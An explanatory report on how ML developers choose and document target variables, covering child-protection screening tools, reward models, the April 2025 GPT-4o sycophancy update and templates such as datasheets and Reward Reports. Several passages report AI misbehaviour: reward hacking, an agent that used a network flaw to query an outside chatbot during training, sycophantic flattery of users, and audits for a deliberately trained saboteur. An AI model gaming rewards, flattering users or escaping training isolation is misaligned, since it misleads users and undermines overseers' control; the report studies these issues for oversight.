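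Defenders of these tools point out that officials without a model use the same flawed records. Allegheny's call screeners could already look up a family's history with child protection, jails and mental health services, but had no consistent way to weigh it. According to the county's 2024 summary, the screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The county's ethics reviewers approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than the alternatives.

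Both points involve circular reasoning. The tool's own score decides which past cases count as high-risk, and "accurate" means good at predicting what the child protection system later did. If the records overstate the danger in some families, a model that follows them closely will look more accurate than a screener who correctly ignores them.

Screeners also know things that aren't in the records (Z in the causal diagram). During the tool's first year, a glitch produced some wrong scores, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the wrong scores shown on screen. A model also applies the same target to every family, whereas different screeners make different mistakes, which may partly cancel out.

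The evidence on race is more favourable to the tool. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between investigation rates for Black and White children fell from 10.6% to 1.8%. The county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) attributes the narrowing of racial gaps to both the tool and "surrounding policy and practice changes". Wang and colleagues cite other research that found following the scores alone would have produced a gap of 20%. Both findings can be true if screeners corrected some of the scores' errors.

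A randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, avoids part of the circularity because it also measured children's hospital stays for injuries, which the agency doesn't decide. The gap between Black and White children in these stays fell by 56% when a similar tool was used. This is better evidence that a model can improve on unaided judgement, but it doesn't show which target the model should predict. Allegheny's first version may also have beaten unaided screeners, but the county had good reasons to drop one of its two targets.

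## Human ratings and reward functions as targets for language models

Companies that build chatbots create their own labels, either by collecting judgments of answers or by writing programs that grade them. They do this because nobody has already recorded which of two possible answers to a question is better. Benefit offices and child protection agencies, by contrast, train models on decisions that officials have already made.

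### From predicting text to earning a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. The next token is the target variable, and the text supplies the labels. A model with only this training produces likely continuations, which may not be helpful answers. For example, it might follow a question with more questions, because questions appear one after another in texts such as exam papers.

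Further training gives the model a different target. OpenAI described its method in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a 2025 account of a failed update. The company first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training process uses reward signals to rate them, then makes highly rated responses more likely. The reward function is the rule that produces the rating, and it serves as the target.

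The rating often comes from a second model, called a reward model. To train one, a company shows people two answers to the same prompt and records which they prefer. (Another language model can also do the comparing.) The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference in scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

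If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Training widens the gap between the scores if raters choose A more often than that, and narrows it if they choose A less often.

Each rater's recorded choice between answers is a label used to train the reward model. Tests on held-back choices measure how well the model predicts what raters choose, but not whether the raters chose the better answer.

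Suppose that raters shown two equally good answers choose the more flattering one 60% of the time. Inverting the formula gives flattery a value of ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ 0.41 points. Suppose also that a factual error is so hard to spot that raters choose the correct answer only 55% of the time. Correctness is then worth about 0.20 points. If the two effects are additive, an accurate reward model will score a flattering wrong answer about 0.2 points above a plain correct one.

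Reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the raters' preference for flattery. They preferred it only 60% of the time, but the model earns the highest score by flattering every time. Companies usually penalise a model when its outputs differ too much from those of the model they started with, which limits the exaggeration but does not remove its cause.

### Automatic graders

For code and mathematics, a program can supply the reward by running tests on the code or comparing the final answer with a known one. It typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reward then doesn't depend on a rater's taste, and scoring is practical on a large scale. In a small experiment in *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained models for 100 steps, with 32 prompts per step and 16 responses to each prompt, which gave 51,200 responses to score. For part of their work, they used questions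 with checkable answers, including MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions.

The training method, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the average for all responses to the same prompt. A response earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so if 4 of 16 responses pass, the average is 0.25. A passing response is then 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while a failing one is 0.25 below it and becomes less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison.

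An automatic grader is still a proxy. Code can pass every test and fail in use, and a model can pick the right option in a medical exam for the wrong reason. *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published by OpenAI in December 2016, gave an early example of what researchers call reward hacking. An agent playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles hitting targets that earned points, instead of finishing the race.

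Stronger models have more ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on an information-search task exploited a fault in the training environment's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A grader that checked only the final answer would have rewarded this. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and the company stopped the task about two and a half hours later.

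### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to make responses look preferable without improving them.

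OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. According to the longer one, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

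OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, so the figures below are invented. They show how such a shift could happen if the total reward is (1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Thumbs reward | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if w = 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Total if w = 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Total if w = 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

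If the weight on thumbs ratings starts at 20%, raising it by ten points leaves the frank answer ahead. Two such increases put the flattering answer ahead, although each would look harmless if tested separately. OpenAI often tests training adjustments separately before combining them. Its early assessment was that each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own but may have helped shift the model toward flattery once the changes were combined.

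The company then checked the combined model in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some found it slightly "off", and some worried about its tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
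| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback. A model trained to win thumbs-ups would probably do well with test users whether or not its answers had improved. Britain's benefits department has a similar difficulty when it judges a fraud model by caseworkers' refusals. The expert testers were better able to notice the problem because they considered more than approval.

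OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made this research part of its release process. The company therefore had to decide whether to release the model based on good quantitative results, despite a few testers' unease. It released the model because the users who had tried it responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

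By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also describes thumbs ratings as part of how it teaches its models, whereas the second explanation describes a signal based on them as an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time the company had used such a reward, and considered including thumbs-up data at all "risky". OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before. A dated list of reward signals and their weights,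 such as researchers have proposed under the name Reward Reports, would show whether it had.

Neither explanation describes an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs signal. The incident is therefore strong evidence that the company's checks could miss a serious fault, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the fault.

OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good
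- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, including tests of whether models follow its published principles
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

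Only the last of these promises would change the target. The others would help OpenAI catch a bad model after training it or tell users more about the model. The company did not commit to reviewing a new reward signal before using it in training.

Such a review could have found part of the problem. OpenAI already had the thumbs data, so it could have checked whether people gave more thumbs-ups to answers that agreed with them than to equally good answers that didn't. But this check would not have shown how the new signal would interact with the other changes, an interaction that OpenAI thinks was important.

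### Published intentions and actual rewards

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic has a similar document, called a constitution, for its Claude models. These documents supply the goal, which is one part of a target record, but they don't specify which reward signals the company used in a training run or how much each one counted.

OpenAI says that when choosing rewards, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Following the Spec can conflict with the other criteria. In April 2025, the Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the reward apparently encouraged it. An auditor who read only the Spec would have missed this problem. OpenAI later acknowledged that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations.

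Outsiders can rarely make the comparison. In 2026 OpenAI published research showing that reinforcement learning aimed at traits such as truthfulness could improve a model's behaviour more broadly. Samyani and Jozdien wanted to repeat the work, but had to use their own training environments and data because they did not know the details of OpenAI's. Companies may well keep internal records of their rewards even when they publish none.

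### Reviews before and after a training run

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Its "aspirational north star" is for this documentation to be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

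*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, adds that the requirement applies to starting a run as well as continuing one. Staff should review the training data by hand and automatically, and adjust the graders. They should also use AI agents to find and repair training environments in which a model could score well by cheating. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report that identifies possible flaws in the safety argument, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run.

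Of OpenAI's published practices, this comes closest to an audit of the target before training. The dissent report is a particularly useful idea because a team that designed a reward has reason to believe in it. But the review is mainly about the risk that a model will misbehave, and it could show that a model can't cheat a grader without showing that the grader rewards the right thing. A model that flatters people to earn thumbs-ups, for example, is doing what the reward encourages, not exploiting a bug in the training software. The guidelines were also new, and according to the report, OpenAI was still putting them into practice. The report gives no example of a review that led anyone to change a reward.

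A company can also learn about a reward from a smaller training run. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did "smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess model behavior", according to a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Trial runs can reveal effects that nobody would predict from a written description, including interactions between reward signals. They are less useful if the larger model responds differently to the same reward.

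The safety reviews in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, take place after training. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the document divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. Training belongs to the research stage. To move to the next stage, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model and monitoring what it does, because it does not think alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm on its own.

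Before staff can use a model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some of these tests replay records of real work with the company's coding assistant to see how the new model tends to behave. If the results are bad, OpenAI could change the reward for a later run, but it will already have trained one model on the original reward.

An earlier document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, is also a poor guide to rewards. It covers catastrophic and other large-scale risks, mainly in models the company has released, and allows risk assessment during development as well as after release.

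Anthropic has also published research on auditing trained models. Its *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, a tool that automatically tests a model's behaviour in many scenarios, and a study of whether audits before release can catch a model that researchers trained to sabotage the company. According to its title, the study found that these audits can catch an "overt" saboteur. A model that has learned a slightly wrong goal from a flawed reward might be harder to catch, since its behaviour would often look helpful.

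### The same reward can teach different things

Even with a complete record of a sensible reward, a reviewer could not know what the model will learn. Developers can score only responses to the prompts they use in training, and the model will receive many others. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

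*Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases resembling a test of fictional ethical dilemmas improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people about ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite a different task. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped. Someone who had read only descriptions of the training tasks might reasonably have expected the direct approach to work best.

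The starting model also matters. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced OpenAI's main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Training for good traits improved its behaviour in areas the training had not covered and made it more resistant to prompts that told it to adopt a bad character. The results were much weaker on two other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

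Lindsey's team is trying to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes by examining a model's internal activity. Developers can often learn why a model did something by reading its written reasoning, but Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models reason more without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A developer who reads only its answers and written reasoning may find it harder to tell whether the model has learned the intended goal or just a way to score well.

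## What datasheets, model cards and other records ask about the target

YouTube's 2012 post on watch time and OpenAI's Model Spec each recorded part of the reasoning behind a target, in a format the company chose. Since 2018, researchers have published templates with set questions so that developers cover the same points and readers know where to find them. Most of these templates document something else, such as a dataset or a finished model, and mention the target only briefly.

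A full target record would state the goal, the chosen target, the alternatives the team rejected, its reasons, and the known gaps between the target and the goal. The record could prevent a mistake only if the team wrote it before training.

### The label question in a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document explaining how and why it was made, like the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Its template has about 50 questions, including "For what purpose was the dataset created?" and "Is there a label or target associated with each instance?" Creators who answer yes to the second must describe the label or target. No question covers why they chose it, what else they considered or whether it suits the dataset's purpose.

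A few other datasheet questions relate more closely to the target. Dataset creators explain whether they observed the data directly or derived it from other data, and whether anyone validated the derived data. They also list known errors and tasks for which people should not use the dataset.

The insurance data behind the care-management tool is a good test of these questions. The answers below are invented, but a conscientious person could have written them.

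| Topic of the question | Plausible answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To pay hospitals and doctors for treatment |
| Label | Yes, the patient's total medical spending in the following year |
| How the creators obtained it | By adding up the patient's insurance claims |
| Errors | Some late and duplicate claims |
| Unsuitable tasks | None known |

The datasheet's writer has answered every question without considering whether spending is a good measure of medical need. An alert reader might still notice that a hospital is using payment data to find sick people. This is roughly how Gebru and colleagues expected datasheets to work. They thought a datasheet might contain enough information to reveal a lack of construct validity, though they did not intend it to demonstrate validity.

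Adding a question about the label to datasheets would only partly document the choice of target, because the people who create a dataset often don't make that choice. Obermeyer and colleagues trained models on three different labels from the same hospital's records. One datasheet could have described those records accurately for all three models, so it could not have explained the choice of label.

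The timing of the questions is more helpful, since creators should read them all before collecting any data, then answer each group at the relevant stage. Gebru and colleagues don't want software to fill in the answers, because they want creators to think about the questions and perhaps change their plans. But a team that reuses old records starts after someone else has collected the data, so one of the most useful questions for that team is whether the creators kept the raw data. With the original credit scores, for example, a team could replace a label that records only whether each score was above 500.

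### What a model card covers

A model card is a one- or two-page description of a trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish one with each model they release, mainly to show buyers and users how well it works for different groups of people. Such results can look perfect even when the labels miss half the need in one group, as the two-group example at the start showed.

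*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) counts nine sections in the proposed model card. Developers describe the model's intended uses and explain why they chose their performance metrics, but none of the prompts covers what the target variable is or why they chose it. They can keep the description of the training data short if they cannot share details.

The prompt about out-of-scope uses is more promising, because it asks developers to mention any technology that people might easily confuse with their model. The maker of a cost predictor could write, "This model predicts spending. Do not use it to measure medical need." A hospital that read this warning could buy a different tool or combine the score with other information. The warning would also make it harder for the maker and the hospital to each assume that the other had checked the target. But the maker would have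 trained the model before anyone read the card.

### Templates that require a reason

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) presents a checklist for research papers about clinical prediction models. Authors must define the outcome and time horizon, give "the rationale for choosing this outcome", and state whether they assessed it the same way across social groups. Other items cover known health inequalities and any treatments the patients received. The treatment information could reveal the kind of problem that made asthma look protective in the pneumonia data.

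It would have been hard to answer these items fully for the care-management tool without mentioning that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Authors could still complete an item with a weak reason, such as that everyone in the field predicts cost. Collins and colleagues emphasise that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. They recommend using it early in the writing process, when researchers have usually already built the model. Their shorter checklist for abstracts includes the outcome and time horizon but not the reason for choosing them.

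More specialised guidelines can help authors be precise. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* tells authors to specify details such as the threshold on a patient questionnaire that counts as the outcome. They must also justify how long they followed patients, since the risk of many outcomes changes over time.

The most searching questions about the link between a measure and a construct come from psychology. *Measurement Schmeasurement* (Flake and Fried, 2020) lists six, including "What is your construct?" and "Why and how did you select your measure?" Researchers who answer them report the evidence that the measure is valid, or say there is none. If they changed the measure, they explain why and whether they did so before or after collecting data.

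This information matters because researchers have many measures to choose from. With a ten-item questionnaire, they can include or omit each item, which gives 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible total scores. A researcher who tries several scores and reports only one can make a convenient choice look like the obvious one.

The last of the six questions is whether researchers created a measure "on the fly". If so, they should justify not using an existing one. Many machine learning targets would count as such measures, because developers make them from records kept for another purpose.

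*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes records of what a system is optimising for. Designers list the metrics in the reward and explain why they chose them. They also list metrics that they monitor but left out of the reward, and explain why they left them out, which is close to listing rejected alternatives. Further questions cover how the designers weighted the parts of the reward, when their measurements are valid, and known cases of reward hacking.

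For the GPT-4o update, the weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have belonged in such a report, and OpenAI could have listed sycophancy as something to monitor separately. The report also has a changelog where designers record when and why they changed the system. They are supposed to schedule reviews of it and name events that would prompt an earlier review.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), an earlier policy paper, proposes that designers write the reports in advance, including for systems they have not yet trained. Gilbert and colleagues' main example came later in the process. They worked with the designers of Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released in August 2022, to compile a report from material that Meta had published. Its questions included which metrics were used to evaluate the chatbot's performance and what outputs would make the designers take it offline.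 This example can't show whether writing the report before training would have led Meta to choose a different reward.

### Registering the target before training

In medicine and psychology, many researchers register their plans before an experiment, so readers can see which decisions they made before knowing the results. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) adapt this practice for machine learning in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*.

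Their example of the problem is a model that predicts how often people will share a social media post. Its accuracy can be close to 100% if the target is whether a post gets at least ten shares, but it explains only about 35% of the variation if the target is the number of shares. The first result looks far better because few posts reach ten shares. If 5 posts in 1,000 do, a model that predicts "no" for every post is 99.5% accurate. A researcher who tried both targets might publish only the first result.

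Under the proposal, researchers complete one form before training and another before the final test. On the first form, they answer "What is the main outcome of interest and how is it measured?" On the second, they report any changes. The dated forms would show whether a team changed its target after seeing how well a model predicted it.

Researchers can explore the data before completing the first form, but must not examine how the features relate to the outcome. They may count missing answers, for example, but not calculate correlations. In a trial of the forms, Hofman and colleagues enforced this rule by shuffling the outcome columns, so participants could see how many teenagers had given each answer but not which behaviours went with it. Any team could do the same to keep performance figures from influencing its first choice of target.

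The forms do not require researchers to explain their choice of outcome. Their sample answers are about predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, where the recorded outcome is almost identical to what the researcher wants to know, so they do not show how to describe a gap between the two. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that someone can preregister a model that optimises "a poor proxy for success in a real-world deployment".

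| Template | Goal | Target | Rejected alternatives | Reasons for the target | Known gaps | When people fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Yes, for the dataset | Yes | No | No | Partly | In stages, while creating the dataset |
| Model card | Yes, as intended use | No direct question | No | No | Partly | When releasing a trained model |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | When writing a paper |
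| Flake and Fried's questions | Yes, as the construct | Yes | Only for a new measure | Yes | Yes | From planning onwards |
| Reward Report | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Before release, with later updates |
| Preregistration | Yes, as the research question | Yes | No | No | No | Before training and again before testing |

None of the six covers everything in a target record. Preregistration has the clearest deadline but no question about whether the target is a good one. Researchers usually complete the TRIPOD+AI item on reasons for the target after the work is done. Guerdan and colleagues write that existing documentation guidelines don't help a team judge whether a target borrowed from another project will suit its own. They suggest comparing the two projects' goals, data and reasons.

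### A sample target record

The example record below combines the timing of preregistration with questions from the other templates. In it, a fictional hospital wants to build its own model for a care-management programme.

| Entry | What the team wrote on 9 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find the patients who would benefit most from extra nursing and primary care |
| Decision | Which 500 patients the programme will contact this year |
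| Construct | Medical need over the next 12 months if the patient gets only ordinary care |
| Target | Number of the patient's chronic illnesses that flare up within 12 months |
| Source of labels | Diagnoses, test results and prescriptions in the hospital's records |
| Rejected alternatives | Total cost, because we spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Emergency visits, because they also depend on how easily people can see a doctor. A health survey, because only 8% of patients answered the last one |
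| Reasons | Flare-ups harm patients, and good care can often prevent them |
| What else affects the target | People who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded flare-ups. So do past members of the programme, if it helped them |
| Known gaps | The sickest patients may not benefit most. The target omits pain and most mental illness, and counts mild asthma the same as heart failure |
| Reason to reconsider | Doctors who review a sample of patients disagree with the labels more often for one group than for others |
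| Performance figures seen before choosing | None |
| Responsible | The programme's lead doctor and the head of data science |

The entry on what else affects the target comes from a suggestion by Guerdan and colleagues that teams list causes of an outcome that have nothing to do with the construct. In this record, the entry covers two problems. First, the labels will understate the needs of people who have trouble getting care, so the new target reduces the problem with cost but doesn't remove it. Second, the team wants to know what would happen to patients without the programme's help, so it should not simply treat past members of the programme like everyone else.

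The team also keeps a list of versions.

| Version | Decision | What prompted it | Had the team seen performance figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 12 January | Predict total cost | Other hospitals' tools predict cost | No |
| 2, 9 February | Predict flare-ups instead | Black patients had cost $1,500 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses | No |
| 3, 2 March | Stop counting a repeat prescription as a flare-up | A doctor read 100 patients' records and found 14 with the wrong count | Yes, from a trial model |
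| 4, 16 March | Keep kidney disease in the target, despite a proposal to drop it | The trial model predicted kidney disease poorly | Yes |

The team had seen performance figures before it made the last two decisions, but only the proposal to drop kidney disease was a response to them. The change on 2 March followed evidence that some labels were wrong. A reviewer who saw only the final target would not know this, or that the team had first copied its target from other hospitals.

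A team can keep versions of the record with its code, as Hofman and colleagues suggest for preregistration forms, since version-control software already dates each change. But participants in their trial pointed out that a researcher could register one plan and quietly follow another. One wanted software to log each step of data preparation and training so that others could compare the work with the plan.

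The record gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge, though it doesn't prove that flare-ups are a good measure of need. The reviewer might ask how many patients had not seen a doctor in the past year, and whether the hospital could assess some of them directly.

### Whether people complete the records

A record can improve a bad target only if someone completes it, someone notices the problem and the team changes the target. Suppose teams write an adequate record in 60% of projects with a bad target, someone notices the problem in half of those, and the team then changes the target 40% of the time. The records would lead teams to correct 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 12% of the bad targets. These rates are invented, but they show why a high completion rate alone is weak evidence that records work.

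IASSIST's *Data Sheets in Practice* (2024) notes that using the datasheet template is generally voluntary. While developing the template, Gebru and colleagues tried their questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers moved those questions into the sections on each stage of the work. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced direct questions about legal compliance with factual ones.

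"Datasheets for Datasets" warns that datasheets take time to write and can expose a company to legal risk. A target record could be riskier, because it lists known faults. Internal messages at YouTube became evidence in court, and a company's lawyers might worry that an entry headed "known gaps" could be used the same way. Teams therefore have a reason to leave that entry vague.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet for every training dataset they admit to their registry. If developers can train only on registered datasets, this rule ensures that a datasheet exists before training, but someone could still answer "none known" to every difficult question.

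*TEDI* (2025) applied 143 questions with checkable answers to the documentation of more than 100 multimodal datasets, which combine types of data such as images and text. It found that many datasets popular with researchers fall short of minimum ethical standards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. This effect gives developers some incentive to write a card, but it doesn't show that readers learned what the model's target was or chose better models.

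Experience in psychology suggests that researchers who are familiar with construct validity can still keep poor records. Flake and Fried cite a review of seven journals on health education and behaviour in which 40% to 93% of measures, depending on the journal, had no evidence of validity. In a review of emotion research, 69% of 356 uses of a measure came with no reference to earlier research or to a systematic process for developing the measure.

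Missing evidence of a measure's validity can be a useful warning. Flake and Fried cite studies of common psychological measures in which those with less published evidence of validity were less likely to perform well in new data. This may be because researchers publish more evidence about measures that work. Writing more about a poor measure would not improve it.

### Whether readers notice problems

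The best evidence that documentation helps readers comes from Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*. Boyd gave machine learning engineers an unfamiliar dataset for a facial recognition problem and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Some also received a datasheet. According to a summary by Mishra (2021), 23 engineers took part, and all but one of those given the datasheet opened it.

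Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than engineers without one. They also relied heavily on the datasheet to work out details of a problem, such as whom it might affect and what they could do about it. This comparison is stronger evidence than a survey of opinions would be.

The study was small, though, and Boyd supplied a completed datasheet. In practice, the datasheet may be vague or missing, and an engineer with a deadline might not read it as closely as a study participant would. Boyd measured whether engineers noticed ethical problems in general. An engineer who spots a privacy problem in a set of photographs might not question whether health care cost represents medical need, particularly if the datasheet doesn't cover it.

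The engineers in Boyd's study read about data that other people had collected. A team may be less likely to see faults in a target it chose itself, so Boyd's results are better evidence for giving the record to someone outside the team than for having the team fill it in.

### Whether a record changes the target

Hofman and colleagues' trial of preregistration is better evidence about writing a record. Six PhD students used preregistration forms in 90-minute sessions while building models to predict depression in teenagers. They could choose the outcome from 12 survey questions, including one on agreement with the statement "Life often seems meaningless."

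Two of the six chose a general question about how happy the teenager was, which had far fewer missing answers than most of the other questions. General happiness is not the same as the absence of depression, but the form didn't require them to justify the choice. The trial shows that someone can complete a record without addressing the most important question about the target.

The forms did seem to limit later changes. Several students needed reminders to commit to one approach. Hofman and colleagues think that without the form, these students would probably have tried different versions of the prediction problem and picked one by its performance. Students could not change their answers once training began. One student concluded during training that a yes-or-no outcome would have been easier to work with, but kept the planned outcome. The same student also kept the planned method of filling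 in missing data after deciding that another was better.

Keeping to the plan stops a student from choosing a target for its better results, but it can also leave a mistake in place. The full proposal allows changes as long as researchers report them. All but one of the students saw benefits in the forms, though two mentioned the time and effort they took. With six participants and no comparison group, the trial can't show how much difference the forms made.

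| Evidence | Did people complete the record? | Did a reader notice a problem? | Did the target change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TEDI* | Measured what the documentation contained | Not measured | Not measured |
| *What's documented in AI?* | Analysed existing cards and their effect on downloads | Not measured | Not measured |
| Boyd | Supplied the datasheet | Measured, for ethical problems in general | Not measured |
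| Hofman and colleagues | Yes, with reminders | Observed informally | The rules of the trial prevented changes |

None of these studies measured whether records led teams to choose better targets. A good record may not be enough, since Allegheny County documented its choice unusually well and still put the re-report target into use.

Guo and colleagues' experiment with relevance scores is more encouraging. It suggests that information about validity can change people's choice if they see it while they are still choosing, although the experiment tested a score on a screen rather than a written record. A similar experiment could randomly assign some teams to complete a target record before training, then ask experts to judge every team's chosen target without knowing which teams had completed a record.

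## Tests that compare candidate targets

The fictional hospital dropped total cost as its target after comparing spending on equally ill Black and White patients. That check needed only the hospital's records, but others require a team to train a trial model on each candidate target and see whom it would select. A team can do both kinds of check before it trains the final model, while the target is still easy to change.

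### Comparing a label with a second measure

Let Y be the label, G a person's group, and H a second measure of the construct, such as the number of chronic illnesses. For two groups a and b, the average label should match at every level h of H:

E[Y | H = h, G = a] = E[Y | H = h, G = b]

In the care-management data, the two groups' costs differed by an average of $1,801 a year. A team should also compare the groups at each level of sickness, because a gap among the sickest patients can cancel an opposite gap among the healthiest in the average.

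The calculation is easy, but most datasets don't include H. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that papers on fairness methods often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias. A team may therefore have to collect H for a sample of cases.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes how to audit labels that AI models gave to LinkedIn job postings, such as whether a job was remote. The auditors divide the postings into ten bands by how likely the AI is to apply the label, and sample labelled and unlabelled postings from each band. The share of labelled postings that are wrong is highest in the low bands, while most of the postings that the AI should have labelled but didn't are in the high bands. For one model's labels, the first 350 postings were enough to determine which kind of error was causing the bias.

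The people reading the postings must not see the pay, which is the outcome under study, because it might lead them to label well-paid jobs as remote. For the same reason, a doctor who judges patients' needs for an audit shouldn't see what their care cost.

H should also come from different evidence than the label. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) warns that two measures can agree just because both draw on the same passage, so it recomputes one of them from a separate passage. A count of illnesses from insurance claims has a similar weakness as a check on cost, since both depend on the same doctor visits.

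### Missing labels, circular definitions and drift

Some faults in a target can be found without a second measure. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 42 tasks in which models predict people's preferences among texts ranging from jokes to mathematical proofs. They audited every label and replaced or withdrew several.

One label was meant to identify contributions that went smoothly through review at mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics. A contribution was labeled positive if reviewers had opened no discussion threads about it. The label was circular, because a model given the review records could score perfectly by checking whether a contribution had any threads. The researchers therefore switched to predicting whether maintainers accepted the contribution.

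The replacement target lacked some judgments. Of 985 rejected contributions, 504 had closed without any reviewer engaging with them, often because of a software conflict or because the work was unfinished. Nobody had judged their quality, so the researchers dropped them. Public comments on proposed regulations had a similar problem, because "no response" meant only that the researchers' software had not found one.

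Another label for those comments marked each one as successful if any of the agency's responses to it reported a change to the rule. Suppose each response independently has a 20% chance of reporting a change. A comment with one response then has a 20% chance of success, and a comment with five has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance, whatever its quality. In the real data, the number of responses alone predicted the label with an AU-ROC of 0.695. When the researchers labeled each comment by the majority of its responses instead, the AU-ROC fell to 0.589, closer to the 0.5 expected by chance.

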